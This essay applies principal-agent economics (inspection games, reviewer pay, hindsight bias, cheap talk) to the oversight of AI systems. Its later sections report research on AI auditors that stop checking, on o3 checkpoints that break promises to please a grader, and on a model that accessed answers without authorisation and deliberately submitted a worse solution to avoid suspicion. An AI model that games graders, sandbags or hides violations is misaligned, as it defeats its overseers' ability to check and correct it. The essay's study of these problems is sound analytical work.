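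Saig and colleagues therefore also study a client who may use an inspection only to reduce the payment. In the example above, suppose she inspects a share p of the jobs and pays the same amount for every job unless an inspection shows bad work. The payment must be at least 1/p to make good work worthwhile, so each job costs her at least 1/p + p, which is never less than 2. So random inspection gains her nothing here, though Saig and colleagues find other cases where it helps.

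One study tested selective inspection on real data, using three older OpenAI models and assuming that an answer is worth $2 to the client if it beats a reference answer. Under the best contract, the client pays $0.03 for any answer over 250 characters without checking it, sends shorter answers to human judges, and pays $0.47 for each one they prefer to the reference. The client made $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than under the best alternative without selective checking. But the provider in this study chooses only which model to run. A more capable provider might also learn what wins over the judges.

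### When the principal cannot commit

Suppose a test costs the shop owner 1, and a diluted barrel she misses costs her 50 in lost customers. If her supplier never diluted the oil, she would not pay to test it. But if she never tested it, he would dilute every barrel. Economists call this an inspection game. It has no equilibrium in which either side does the same thing every time, so she tests some barrels and he dilutes some.

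She is willing to test only some of the barrels if a test is worth exactly what it costs her. If he dilutes a share v of the barrels, a test saves her v × d × 50 on average, so

v = 1/(50d).

The agent is willing to dilute only some of the barrels if his expected penalty equals his gain of 10, and this determines how often the principal tests. The testing rate is 4 per cent when a test catches half of the diluted barrels, and 40 per cent when it catches one in twenty.

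The table shows the result for several cases. Her loss includes the tests and the diluted barrels she misses. The last column gives her loss if she could commit to a testing rate.

| What changes | Barrels tested | Barrels diluted | Loss per barrel | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tests catch 50%, penalty 100) | 20% | 4% | 2 | 0.2 |
| The penalty is 200 | 10% | 4% | 2 | 0.1 |
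| Tests catch 5% | 100% | 100% | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Tests catch 5% and the penalty is 1,000 | 20% | 40% | 20 | 0.2 |
| The same, but a test costs 0.1 | 20% | 4% | 2 | 0.02 |

Doubling the penalty halves how often the principal tests and leaves the amount of dilution unchanged. If she kept testing a fifth of the barrels, the supplier would stop diluting, but then she would have no reason to test. She therefore tests less, until he is just tempted to dilute again. The amount of dilution depends only on what makes testing worthwhile for her, which his penalty doesn't affect.

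The political scientist George Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about crime and policing, concluding that harsher penalties have no effect on crime in equilibrium under a wide variety of conditions. This result is often called the paradox of penalties.

*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls this result misleading for tax evasion, partly because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. A tax office that keeps the fines, for example, has more reason to audit when fines go up. If the shop owner kept the 100 her supplier loses, catching him would be worth 150 to her and dilution would fall from 4 per cent to 1.3 per cent. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) argues that the paradox disappears in finite populations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence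 from laboratory experiments. Higher punishment does reduce inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders respond to it more than the theory predicts.

The paradox is therefore probably too strong a description of how people behave. But the equilibrium also shows that poor detection hurts the principal in two ways. Each audit is less of a threat to the agent, and each is less useful to her. A larger penalty can offset the first effect, but it can offset the second only if she keeps the money. In the fourth row, she tests as often as in the first and he faces the same expected penalty, but he dilutes ten times as many barrels.

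### Training an AI solver and an AI auditor

Agarwal and colleagues use the inspection game to describe how AI systems learn during training. One AI model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge each answer. Training rewards both, and "incentive" here means only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

The auditor can also be penalised for challenging a good answer. Suppose each challenge costs the auditor 1, a successful one earns it 50, and there is no penalty for a false alarm. In equilibrium, the solver then misbehaves 2 per cent of the time. If the penalty for a false alarm is 10, this rises to 18 per cent, because misbehaviour must be more likely before a challenge is worthwhile for the auditor.

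False alarms also weaken deterrence directly. Agarwal and colleagues show that deterrence depends on how much more often an audit rejects bad work than good work. If the shop owner's test fails half of the diluted barrels but also 30 per cent of the pure ones, diluting a barrel raises its chance of failing the test by only 20 percentage points. The owner then has to test half the barrels, instead of the fifth that would be enough without false alarms.

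When both models learn gradually, they don't reliably settle into the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. They used two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver writes a program or abstains, and the auditor either writes one test meant to expose a bug or abstains. A controller switches between eight sets of rewards, favouring those that have led to good results. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0.5 if the auditor catches it and −1 if it doesn't, and an abstention by the solver scores 0.1.

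The share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong answer fell from 62 to 29 per cent. It stayed at about 60 per cent in three comparison runs, two with fixed rewards for both models and one that trained only the solver. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it was 57 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for one of the fixed-reward versions. The solver achieved this largely by abstaining more often, and it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than that version did. Its abstentions were well chosen, though. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, it got 99 per cent of them wrong. (These results come from one training run per method.)

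In one of the fixed-reward runs, the auditor abstained 99.7 per cent of the time about halfway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had improved and the auditor no longer gained enough from checking it, which would fit the inspection game well. It seems more likely that the auditor was bad at finding bugs, because the solver still gave wrong answers to about 60 per cent of the test problems at the end. The auditor's rewards penalised false alarms and faulty tests but not staying silent about a bug, so an auditor that couldn't reliably find bugs did best by abstaining.

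The value of an audit is proportional to the chance of a violation times the chance of detecting it, so an auditor will stop auditing if either chance is too low. A more capable agent can therefore end the audits by behaving well or by hiding its violations better.

### Paying people to stay vigilant

Audits can also lapse when the agent has no wish to cheat. Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI system to write dosage labels, and a pharmacist reviews them. Careful checking takes £1 worth of effort per label and catches every error. An error that gets through costs the pharmacy £10,000. The owner can't see how carefully the pharmacist checks, so she pays him for each label that turns out to be right.

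The two-outcome model applies here too. If the AI makes errors at rate p, a label the pharmacist checks is certain to be right, and one he doesn't check is right with probability 1 − p. The lowest payment that makes checking worthwhile is £1/p.

| AI error rate | Pay per label for careful checking | Expected harm per label without checking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £20 | £500 | Pay for checking |
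| 1% | £100 | £100 | Either |
| 0.2% | £500 | £20 | Accept the errors |
| 0.1% | £1,000 | £10 | Accept the errors |

When the error rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the pharmacy's costs rise from £20 to £100 per label. The pharmacy is not as well off as it was at 5 per cent until the error rate falls to 0.2 per cent. By then the owner has stopped checking, even though £1 of effort would prevent £20 of harm.

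Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. They find that firms may delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) shows that the same effect can raise finance workers' rents, because better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if they shirk.

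Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if the owner bases a reviewer's pay only on whether the finished work is correct, the pay needed for any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. The result applies both to bonuses for overall accuracy and to payments based on random spot checks.

They propose planting errors instead. The owner could put a deliberate mistake in one label in twenty and pay the pharmacist £20 for each one he corrects. Careful checking then earns him £1 per label on average, however rare the AI's own errors are. The scheme also leaves him no rent, because he earns nothing if he doesn't check.

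The scheme works only if the reviewer can't recognise the planted errors without checking the label. Yin and colleagues suggest creating them by altering the AI's output or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. In their experiments, the method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80 per cent on survey data and 70 per cent on protein data. But they simulated reviewers who respond to bonuses exactly as the model predicts, so these figures don't show how well real people would do.

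Experiments with people support the worry that a confident or more capable AI makes its users less careful. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI system spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse system were more alert and critical.

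Money may not fully solve the problem even for a reviewer who wants to do well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so they can catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. It also notes that AI may increase the amount of work to review. If a review agency receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, it still approves 50% more harmful ones than before.

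In the fact-checking study, the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the rest to people. This makes sense if the AI's errors are honest mistakes, but an agent that wanted to get something past its reviewers could express confidence whenever it tried to. People also have little reason to check an AI system that rarely makes mistakes, so a deliberate violation would have a good chance of going unnoticed.

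### What fails first, and what cheaper auditors can fix

As the agent improves, detection is likely to be the first part of deterrence to fail, because the principal sets the audit rate and the penalty but the agent's skill affects how much an audit reveals. She can offset some of the decline in detection by auditing more often. If the chance that a test catches a violation falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the shop owner who tests a fifth of her barrels can compensate by testing all of them. Below 10 per cent she needs a larger penalty, which limited liability may rule out. The agent may also find more profitable violations, and she would then need a larger penalty even at a higher detection rate.

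If she can't commit to a testing rate, violations start rising sooner as detection gets worse. Any fall in detection makes her audits less worthwhile, so the supplier dilutes more barrels even while she could still deter him by testing more often.

Cheaper auditors help with this second problem. In the last row of the oil table, a tenfold fall in the price of a test exactly offsets the tenfold fall in detection and brings dilution back to 4 per cent. But this works only because the penalty in that row is 1,000; if it were 100, even free tests on every barrel would not deter him.

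The principal could use cheap auditors to check the same work several times. If each test had an independent 5 per cent chance of catching a diluted barrel, three tests per barrel would catch 14 per cent of diluted barrels, enough to deter the supplier even with a penalty of 100. Three copies of one AI auditor would probably catch far fewer, because they would tend to miss the same barrels. If they always missed the same ones, adding more copies would not raise the rate above 5 per cent.

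Agarwal and colleagues, who built the AI solver and auditor, also paired their solver with an auditor less than half its size. The pair scored 0.17 on their scale, not far below the 0.21 that the equal-sized pair scored in one evaluation. They suggest the technique might therefore help weaker systems oversee stronger ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the fully trained solver also scored about 0.18 with the untrained auditor. Most of the final score evidently came from the solver's own restraint, so it is a poor measure of how much a small auditor can catch.

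An AI auditor is also an agent, so the principal has to give it a reason to work. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a trusted judge every answer the auditor challenges, along with a random sample of those it lets through. The sample is hidden from both the auditor and the agent that wrote the answers, and training can penalise both if the judge finds an error in it. Agarwal and colleagues also note that handing audits to a separately rewarded supervisor can restore the principal's commitment to checking, because the supervisor goes on checking for the reward even when the principal would rather save the money. However, the supervisor and the agent might collude.

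Random review and planted errors can keep an auditor working, but they can't help it recognise a violation that the judge would also miss. If the best laboratory the shop owner can hire can't detect the supplier's blend, testing more barrels won't help. If she plants barrels diluted in ways she already knows about and pays her testers a bonus for finding them, they could earn every bonus without ever noticing the supplier's blend.

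## When the principal judges with bias

The shop owner's tests could miss diluted oil, but she drew the right conclusion from each result. A biased principal can misjudge the agent even with good evidence and plenty of time to read it. Two biases matter especially when she reviews his work afterwards. Hindsight bias leads her to exaggerate how easily he could have foreseen what happened. Outcome bias leads her to judge his decision by how it turned out, even when she knows that chance determined the result.

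### Projecting later knowledge onto the agent

In 1990 the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of songs for listeners to identify. The tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs, but the listeners named only 2.5 per cent. Madarász (2012), in *Information Projection*, treats the tappers' error and hindsight bias as forms of the same mistake, exaggerating how far others share one's information.

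Suppose another person has a piece of information with probability p. Someone who has it herself will think the probability is

(1 − ρ)p + ρ,

where ρ measures her bias. If ρ is 0, she is right. If ρ is 1, she is certain that the other person knows whatever she knows.

Madarász's main example is a radiologist who must recommend a treatment from an ambiguous X-ray. An evaluator reviews the case later, when new scans have shown where the tumour is. A small tumour is much easier to find on the original X-ray once one knows where to look, and the evaluator judges the radiologist partly as if he had known the tumour's location.

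In an invented example, half of all radiologists are skilled. Using only the original X-ray, a skilled radiologist finds the tumour 60 per cent of the time and an unskilled one 20 per cent. With the later scans as well, they would find it 90 and 30 per cent of the time. The radiologist could not have seen those scans, so p is 0, but an evaluator with a bias of ½ reasons as if there were an even chance that he had. She therefore expects skilled radiologists to find 75 per cent of tumours and unskilled ones 25 per cent. The table shows how likely she thinks it is that the radiologist is skilled.

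| What the evaluator sees | No bias | ρ = ½ | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He found the tumour | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| He missed it | 33% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Average over all cases | 50% | 45% | 37.5% |

She judges successes correctly here, because she still thinks a skilled radiologist is three times as likely to succeed as an unskilled one. But she is too harsh about failures, because she underestimates how often skilled radiologists fail. Her average rating is therefore too low, and reviewing more cases will not correct it.

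Madarász proves that the average rating falls as the bias grows and as the evaluator learns more afterwards. If the later scans revealed less, and would have raised the two success rates only to 72 and 24 per cent, the average rating at ρ = ½ would be 48 per cent instead of 45. A more thorough investigation can therefore damage the reputation of an agent who did nothing wrong.

The evaluator can also give too much credit for good luck, as well as too much blame for bad luck, if the later information would have helped skilled people more than unskilled ones. A company's board might praise or blame its chief executive for an unpredictable price shock because it imagines that a good executive would have prepared for it.

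### Choosing evidence with the reviewer in mind

A radiologist who expects such a review can protect himself through the tests he orders. Suppose he can order an MRI scan before making his recommendation, and the evaluator will see the same kind of scan later either way. If he orders it now, she will learn nothing later that he did not know, so she has nothing to project, and his average rating rises from 45 to 50 per cent. This gives him a reason to order the scan even when its cost and delay slightly outweigh its benefit to the patient.

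The two scans are substitutes, because each makes the other less valuable. Other pieces of information are complements, like latitude and longitude, which are much more useful together. A vague early mammogram can complement later scans. Without it, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the agent could have caught the cancer early, so she rates him fairly. But if she has the mammogram, she can use the later scans to find the early signs in it, and may think he should have seen them. His rating then falls to 45 per cent, so he has a reason to avoid the mammogram even if it is the best way to detect the cancer early. Madarász suggests that engineers may be reluctant to record ambiguous warnings of a catastrophe for the same reason.

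When the evaluator is biased, more frequent checks make the agent's choices worse, whereas in the audit models they deterred violations. The unnecessary MRI raises the radiologist's average rating by half a point if the evaluator reviews one case in ten, and by 5 points if she reviews every case. He would choose tests purely on their merits only if nobody reviewed his work or his reviewer had no bias.

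A hospital that knows about the bias can't fix the problem by adding 5 points to every rating. The radiologist would then average 50 per cent without the extra MRI and 55 per cent with it, so he would still gain 5 points by ordering it. Madarász finds that a bonus for success or a charge for each test also fails, because it changes how many tests the radiologist orders without removing his preference for the redundant ones.

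Doctors report both kinds of behaviour. Madarász cites a 2005 survey of 824 physicians in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania, in which 93 per cent said they practised defensive medicine. Among radiologists, 36 per cent reported ordering unnecessary MRIs, and 54 per cent said they often avoided medically worthwhile mammograms. He also cites evidence that reducing doctors' legal liability lowered spending on elderly heart patients without increasing deaths or complications.

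This pattern fits the theory, but other explanations are possible. A cautious doctor might avoid tests that reveal his skill even if his evaluators were unbiased. That wouldn't explain the unnecessary MRIs, but a doctor might order those because he thinks juries are unpredictable. The doctors in the survey reported what they did, which doesn't show whether they were right about how others would judge them.

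### Do agents anticipate the bias?

In *Biases of Others*, Madarasz, Danz and Wang (2014) measured both what principals believed and what agents expected them to believe. They gave principals more information than they gave agents. The principals expected too much of the agents, as if the agents had the same information. The agents showed that they anticipated this when they guessed the principals' estimates and when they chose how to be paid.

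The agents only partly anticipated the bias. In the theory, this is because agents project too, so they partly assume that the principal is as uninformed as they are. *The Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2018), a later version of the study, compared how strongly people projected with how far they anticipated projection by others, and found that the two closely matched the theory. An agent who better understood his principal's point of view would presumably underestimate her bias less and could exploit it more.

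The principal in these examples knows more than the agent, if only because she judges him later, but a principal who knows less can also project. *Projection Equilibrium* (Madarász, 2015) considers investors who know that an adviser has an incentive to exaggerate. Each investor knows how hard it would be for her to check his claims, but the adviser doesn't. An investor who can check easily imagines that he knows this and wouldn't dare to lie to her, so she trusts him too much, while one who would find it hard to check trusts him too little. If the adviser's incentive is strong enough or the asset is complex enough, every investor who might check trusts him too much. So a principal who knows that an agent has a motive to mislead her can still trust him too much if she is wrong about what he knows about her.

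### Punishing bad luck

A principal who can't see an agent's effort might have a sensible reason to blame him when he was only unlucky, because a bad result is evidence that he was lazy. In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) removed this reason by showing principals exactly how much effort each agent had made.

In the experiment, 266 students played 13 rounds with changing partners. The principal won $6 if a die landed on one of her winning numbers. She began with one winning number, and the agent could buy her up to four more for 50 cents each. She saw how many he bought and could then take up to $4 from him, paying 25 cents for each dollar she took. In the basic version she also saw the result of the roll before deciding.

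Principals took away about 36 cents less for each additional number the agent bought. Holding the agent's purchase fixed, they also took away 67 cents less when the principal had won. Bad luck therefore hurt an agent as much as buying nearly two fewer numbers, or reducing effort by 1.4 standard deviations.

The bias can lead a principal to punish the more generous agent more heavily, even when the principal knows what both agents did. By these estimates, an agent who bought one number and was lucky would lose 96 cents, while one who bought two and was unlucky would lose $1.27.

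When principals couldn't see the roll until after they had decided, each extra number reduced the punishment by 57 cents instead of 36. This is 58 per cent more, though the evidence for the difference is fairly weak (p = 0.08). It would matter to an agent who cared only about money. With the roll hidden, buying a number costs 50 cents and saves him 57. With the roll visible, it saves him 36 cents directly and about 11 more by raising the principal's chance of winning by a sixth, which is 47 in total and slightly less than it costs. The bias is therefore large enough to turn a worthwhile purchase into a bad one. (The agents in these two versions did not know which one they were in, so the experiment could not show them responding to the difference.)

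In another version, the principal could choose whether to see the roll before punishing. She would learn the result at the end of the round anyway, so she lost nothing by not looking. Nearly 90 per cent of principals looked when it was free, and 30 per cent looked when they had to pay 25 cents. Having the choice did not make them more careful. Each number an agent bought reduced his punishment by only 7 cents, much less than when principals had no choice.

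Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, found that in simpler tasks, too, people would pay for information that made them worse at predicting how uninformed people would do. In one task, which Madarász describes, people had to estimate how many others could spot the difference between two pictures. The true figure was 20 per cent. People who had paid to learn what the difference was guessed 55 per cent, while those who didn't know it guessed 30 per cent.

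Disappointment can't be the whole explanation for this bias, because outsiders who lost nothing from an agent's bad luck also punished it. Brownback and Kuhn asked people recruited online to punish the agents, again at a small cost to themselves. These judges punished less overall, but bad luck still increased punishment as much as a 1.4 standard deviation fall in effort did.

The bias seems to come partly from a mistaken belief about the agent. Another group of outsiders saw an agent's purchase and the roll from one round, and could earn a dollar by guessing his average purchase over all 13 rounds. They guessed 0.16 numbers higher if he had been lucky. This is a much smaller effect than the one on punishment, equivalent to a quarter of a standard deviation in effort, so mistaken beliefs may not explain all of the bias. But people apparently treated the roll as evidence about the agent's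 character even when they were paid to be accurate.

### An agent who knows how he will be judged

A principal who overreacts to luck the agent can't control will sometimes be too harsh and sometimes too lenient. These errors tend to even out over many jobs, but not once the agent can influence what she sees.

Brownback and Kuhn tested this by letting agents decide whether to reveal the roll before the principal chose a punishment. The agents revealed good luck 85 per cent of the time and bad luck 46 per cent. If half of all rolls won, wins would make up about 65 per cent of the rolls the principals saw. When showing the roll cost 25 cents, 64 per cent of agents paid to show a win. When showing it earned them 25 cents, 40 per cent gave up the money to hide a loss.

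Revealing a win reduced punishment by about 44 cents, and the effect did not fade over the rounds. Revealing a loss made little difference, perhaps because the principals already suspected bad news when they saw nothing. They did not know that the agent controlled what they saw, and a principal who knew might be even more suspicious. When outsiders did the punishing, agents behaved much the same way, and 52 per cent paid to show the outsiders a win.

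These agents were ordinary students who had just learned the rules, and they could only reveal the truth or withhold it. A more capable agent might be able to disguise the result. By the estimates from the basic version, making a loss look like a win would save the agent 67 cents, while buying an extra number would cost him 50 cents and save him 47, so he would do better to spend his money on disguising losses.

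In the two-outcome model, a principal who is too easily impressed by well-written reports is more likely to pass work the agent skipped. If she knows she has this bias, she has to offer a higher wage to get the work done. If she doesn't know, she offers too little, and an agent who sees the bias skips the work and writes a good report.

The second case seems more likely, since so few principals in the experiment tried to protect themselves from the roll of the die. An agent doesn't need to be dishonest or even understand the bias for this to happen, because a principal who keeps rewarding well-written reports will gradually fill her firm with people who write them.

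### AI models that serve the grader

Developers train AI models by rewarding outputs that score well with a grader, which may be a person, a set of tests or another AI model. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two behaviors look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Older AI systems often learned the wrong lesson from a good score. Researchers trained one to collect a coin at the end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right instead. Another, trained to detect pneumonia, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Neither system needed a concept of a grader to make these mistakes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking, in which a model does have a concept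 of a grader and acts on it.

To measure reward-seeking, they changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the two styles. If each copy wrote code in the style it associated with the grader, that was evidence of reward-seeking.

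The conflict between grader and users matters because a model that had learned only the grader's preference might follow it assuming that users shared it. Højmark and colleagues used training instead of describing the grader in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

They first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method generally identified whom each version had been trained to please. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome this.

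Højmark and colleagues then examined four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others. The model's preferences changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

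Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the work only by using it. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
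|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise at about the 87 per cent rate in the table, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader cared about honesty changed its behaviour, but learning that the leadership did had little effect. In one example of its reasoning, it recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, noted that the grader would test the code, and broke its promise. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

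Models that had learned to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points, compared with 2.

These results show that training can make a model follow its judge where the judge and the developers disagree. The researchers supplied the model's beliefs about what the grader wanted, so the results don't show that it can find a judge's biases by itself. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so they may not behave like a released model.

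There are signs that other models can work out what a judge will think without being told. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Hiding a result that is too good requires a more detailed idea of how the judge reasons than hiding bad luck, as the students in the dice experiment did.

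### Can the principal correct for her bias?

Hiding irrelevant results is the remedy with the best experimental support, since principals responded more to effort when they couldn't see the roll. But those principals had a perfect measure of effort and knew the roll was pure chance. In most jobs the result depends on both luck and effort, so a principal who ignored it would lose useful evidence of effort.

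She also shouldn't rely on herself not to look at the result. Somebody else has to withhold it, or she has to set up the review so that it never reaches her. A hospital could ask a second radiologist to read the original X-ray, mixed in with others, without telling him how any of the cases ended.

Madarász also proposes limiting what reviewers learn by examining successes more often than failures. In the radiologist example, the evaluator would look at the later scans only when the radiologist had found the tumour. She could still count his failures, but she would judge them without the later scans. Her average rating would return to 50 per cent, and he would no longer gain by ordering redundant tests. This works perfectly only if the later information would have helped every radiologist in the same proportion, and if merely learning that a treatment failed doesn't reveal too much. It is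 also a poor rule for an agent who might cheat or do deliberate harm, because he could expect nobody to investigate the cases that went badly.

Committing to criteria in advance would stop the principal from inventing a standard after she knows the result. It might also work well on a reward-seeking agent, if the criteria are right. The late version of o3 nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But the criteria have to cover everything that matters, and the agent has to believe someone is applying them. He also learns from the criteria what he can safely neglect, as did the teachers whose pay depended on test scores.

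Outside judges don't share the principal's disappointment, but they help less than one might hope, because the outsiders in the experiment were just as swayed by luck. Adding more judges would not remove a weakness they all share, just as adding more copies of one AI auditor would not.

A developer who catches an AI model exploiting a grader can train it to stop, but Højmark and colleagues warn that this may teach the model only that graders now punish this particular behaviour, and leave it as willing as before to do whatever it thinks graders reward. A model that predicts the new grader correctly will get the same score as one that shares the developer's aims, so the score doesn't show which kind of model the developer has. Højmark and colleagues' test can help, because it changes what the model believes about the grader and shows how the model then behaves.

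All these remedies are harder to use when the agent is more capable than the judge. The second radiologist can assess the original X-ray fairly because he is as skilled as the first. A homeowner who knows nothing about roofs can't assess the builder's plans, but she can see whether the roof leaks. If she hides the result from herself to avoid hindsight bias, she has to judge the builder by his plans, and he can mislead her more easily about those.

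## Taking advice from an agent who knows more

A homeowner who can't judge a builder's plans could ask him what he would do in her place. Answering takes him no money or effort, she can't check the answer, and he may want a bigger job than she does. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a principal can learn from it if she understands the adviser's motives.

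### What cheap talk can convey

The computer example can illustrate their result. The headteacher now makes every purchase herself and asks the IT manager only for advice. The jobs' difficulty is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and for a job of difficulty s she wants a computer of power s. Suppose the manager wants one of power s + 0.1, so his bias is half what it was earlier.

The agent can't credibly tell the principal the exact difficulty. If she believed his figures, he would add 0.1 to each of them. If she then subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2.

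He can credibly say something vaguer, such as "easy" for jobs below some line x and "hard" for jobs above it. She then buys the computer that suits the average job of each kind, which has power x/2 or (1 + x)/2. For this to work, he must be indifferent between the two at the line itself, so the power he wants there, x + b, has to be halfway between them:

x + b = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = ½ − 2b.

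With b = 0.1, the line between easy and hard jobs is at 0.3, and she buys a computer of 0.15 for easy jobs and 0.65 for hard ones. For a job of 0.25 he wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he honestly says "easy". The gap between the two computers keeps him honest because he can't exaggerate by just a little.

He can use at most two messages at this bias, because three would require a bias below 1/12. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero, so he would call every job hard and she would learn nothing. These figures describe the most informative equilibrium; there is also always one in which she ignores him and he says whatever he likes. Sobel and Crawford show that advice takes this form far more generally, and that the adviser in effect reports only which range the truth lies in.

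The formula for the line includes the adviser's bias but not his expertise. He already knows exactly how hard each job is, and learning more about computers would not let him tell her any more.

An adviser who knew less could even be more useful. Suppose the IT manager can tell only which quarter of the difficulty range a job falls in, and the headteacher knows his knowledge is this limited. If he reports the right quarter, he gets a computer 0.1 weaker than he wants for the average job in it, whereas claiming the next quarter up gets him one 0.15 too strong, so he tells the truth. Her average squared loss is then 0.005, compared with 0.031 when he knows the exact difficulty. His loss also falls, from 0.041 to 0.015.

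Pei (2015) finds in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* that an adviser who must work to get his information passes on all of it. He has no reason to gather a detail he would then withhold. But an agent who can learn nearly everything with almost no effort has little reason to avoid learning such details, so greater knowledge can make his advice worse.

### Advice or handing over the decision

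The headteacher could instead let the IT manager choose the computers. The table compares her average loss under the two arrangements. If she had no advice, her loss would be 0.083.

| Adviser's bias | Messages he can use | Loss if he advises | Loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

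Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal should hand over the decision as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. Here she should do so until the bias reaches about 0.29. If he decides, she suffers from his bias but gets the full benefit of his knowledge, whereas if he only advises, most of that knowledge is lost. Cutting the bias from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces her loss a hundredfold if he decides, but only about ninefold if he advises. (The cap on power from the earlier example would do better than either.)

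Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because the agent then proposes what the principal will accept instead of what he knows is suitable.

These comparisons assume that she knows his bias, which matters a great deal when the agent is more capable than she is. Suppose the headteacher believes the bias is 0.1 but it is really 0.5. If she has handed over the decision, her loss is 0.25, three times what it would be with no adviser. If he only advises, the most he can do is say "hard" every time, so she buys 0.65 for every job and her loss is 0.106. That loss would stay the same however much power he wanted, whereas her loss from handing over the decision would keep growing with his bias. Taking advice therefore uses less of a trustworthy agent's knowledge than handing over the decision, but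 it does less damage if she has misjudged his aims.

A principal may also get better advice by having someone filter it. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one. It finds that, for some conflicts of interest, taking advice can be better than handing over the decision if the senior official is biased in the opposite direction and deliberately blurs what the junior tells him. Much like the IT manager's ignorance, the blurring helps by making small exaggerations less worthwhile.

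Keeping the decision protects the principal less when she can only say yes or no. *Accept or Reject* finds that in that case, if she has no information of her own, informative advice leads to the same decisions as letting the agent decide. Suppose projects vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, the principal wants to approve those above 0.5, and the agent wants to approve those above 0.3. He recommends every project above 0.3. Their average quality is 0.65, so she approves them all, including the ones between 0.3 and 0.5 that she would reject if she knew their quality.

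### Facts the adviser can show but not fake

Some claims come with proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such claims to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which an informed party can withhold facts but can't lie about them.

Suppose an installer has a test report that rates a boiler from 1 to 5, and each score is equally likely. He wants the homeowner to think the boiler is as good as possible. If she assumed that a boiler with no report was average, a 3, he would show her every 4 and 5. The boilers without reports would then average 2, so he would do better to show the 3s as well. That would leave only 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so he would show the 2s. Only the worst boilers then come without a report, so she should treat a missing report as a 1. She learns the boiler's score without checking anything, even though he would like to mislead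 her.

This depends on how she interprets silence. If she always treats a missing report as a 3, he hides the 1s and 2s, and she overrates those boilers by 1.5 points on average. Naive customers can also leave sceptical ones less informed. If half his customers are naive and he can't tell which, hiding a 2 gets him an average rating of 2.25, so he hides it. The sceptical customers then rightly suspect a bad boiler but can't tell whether it is a 1 or a 2.

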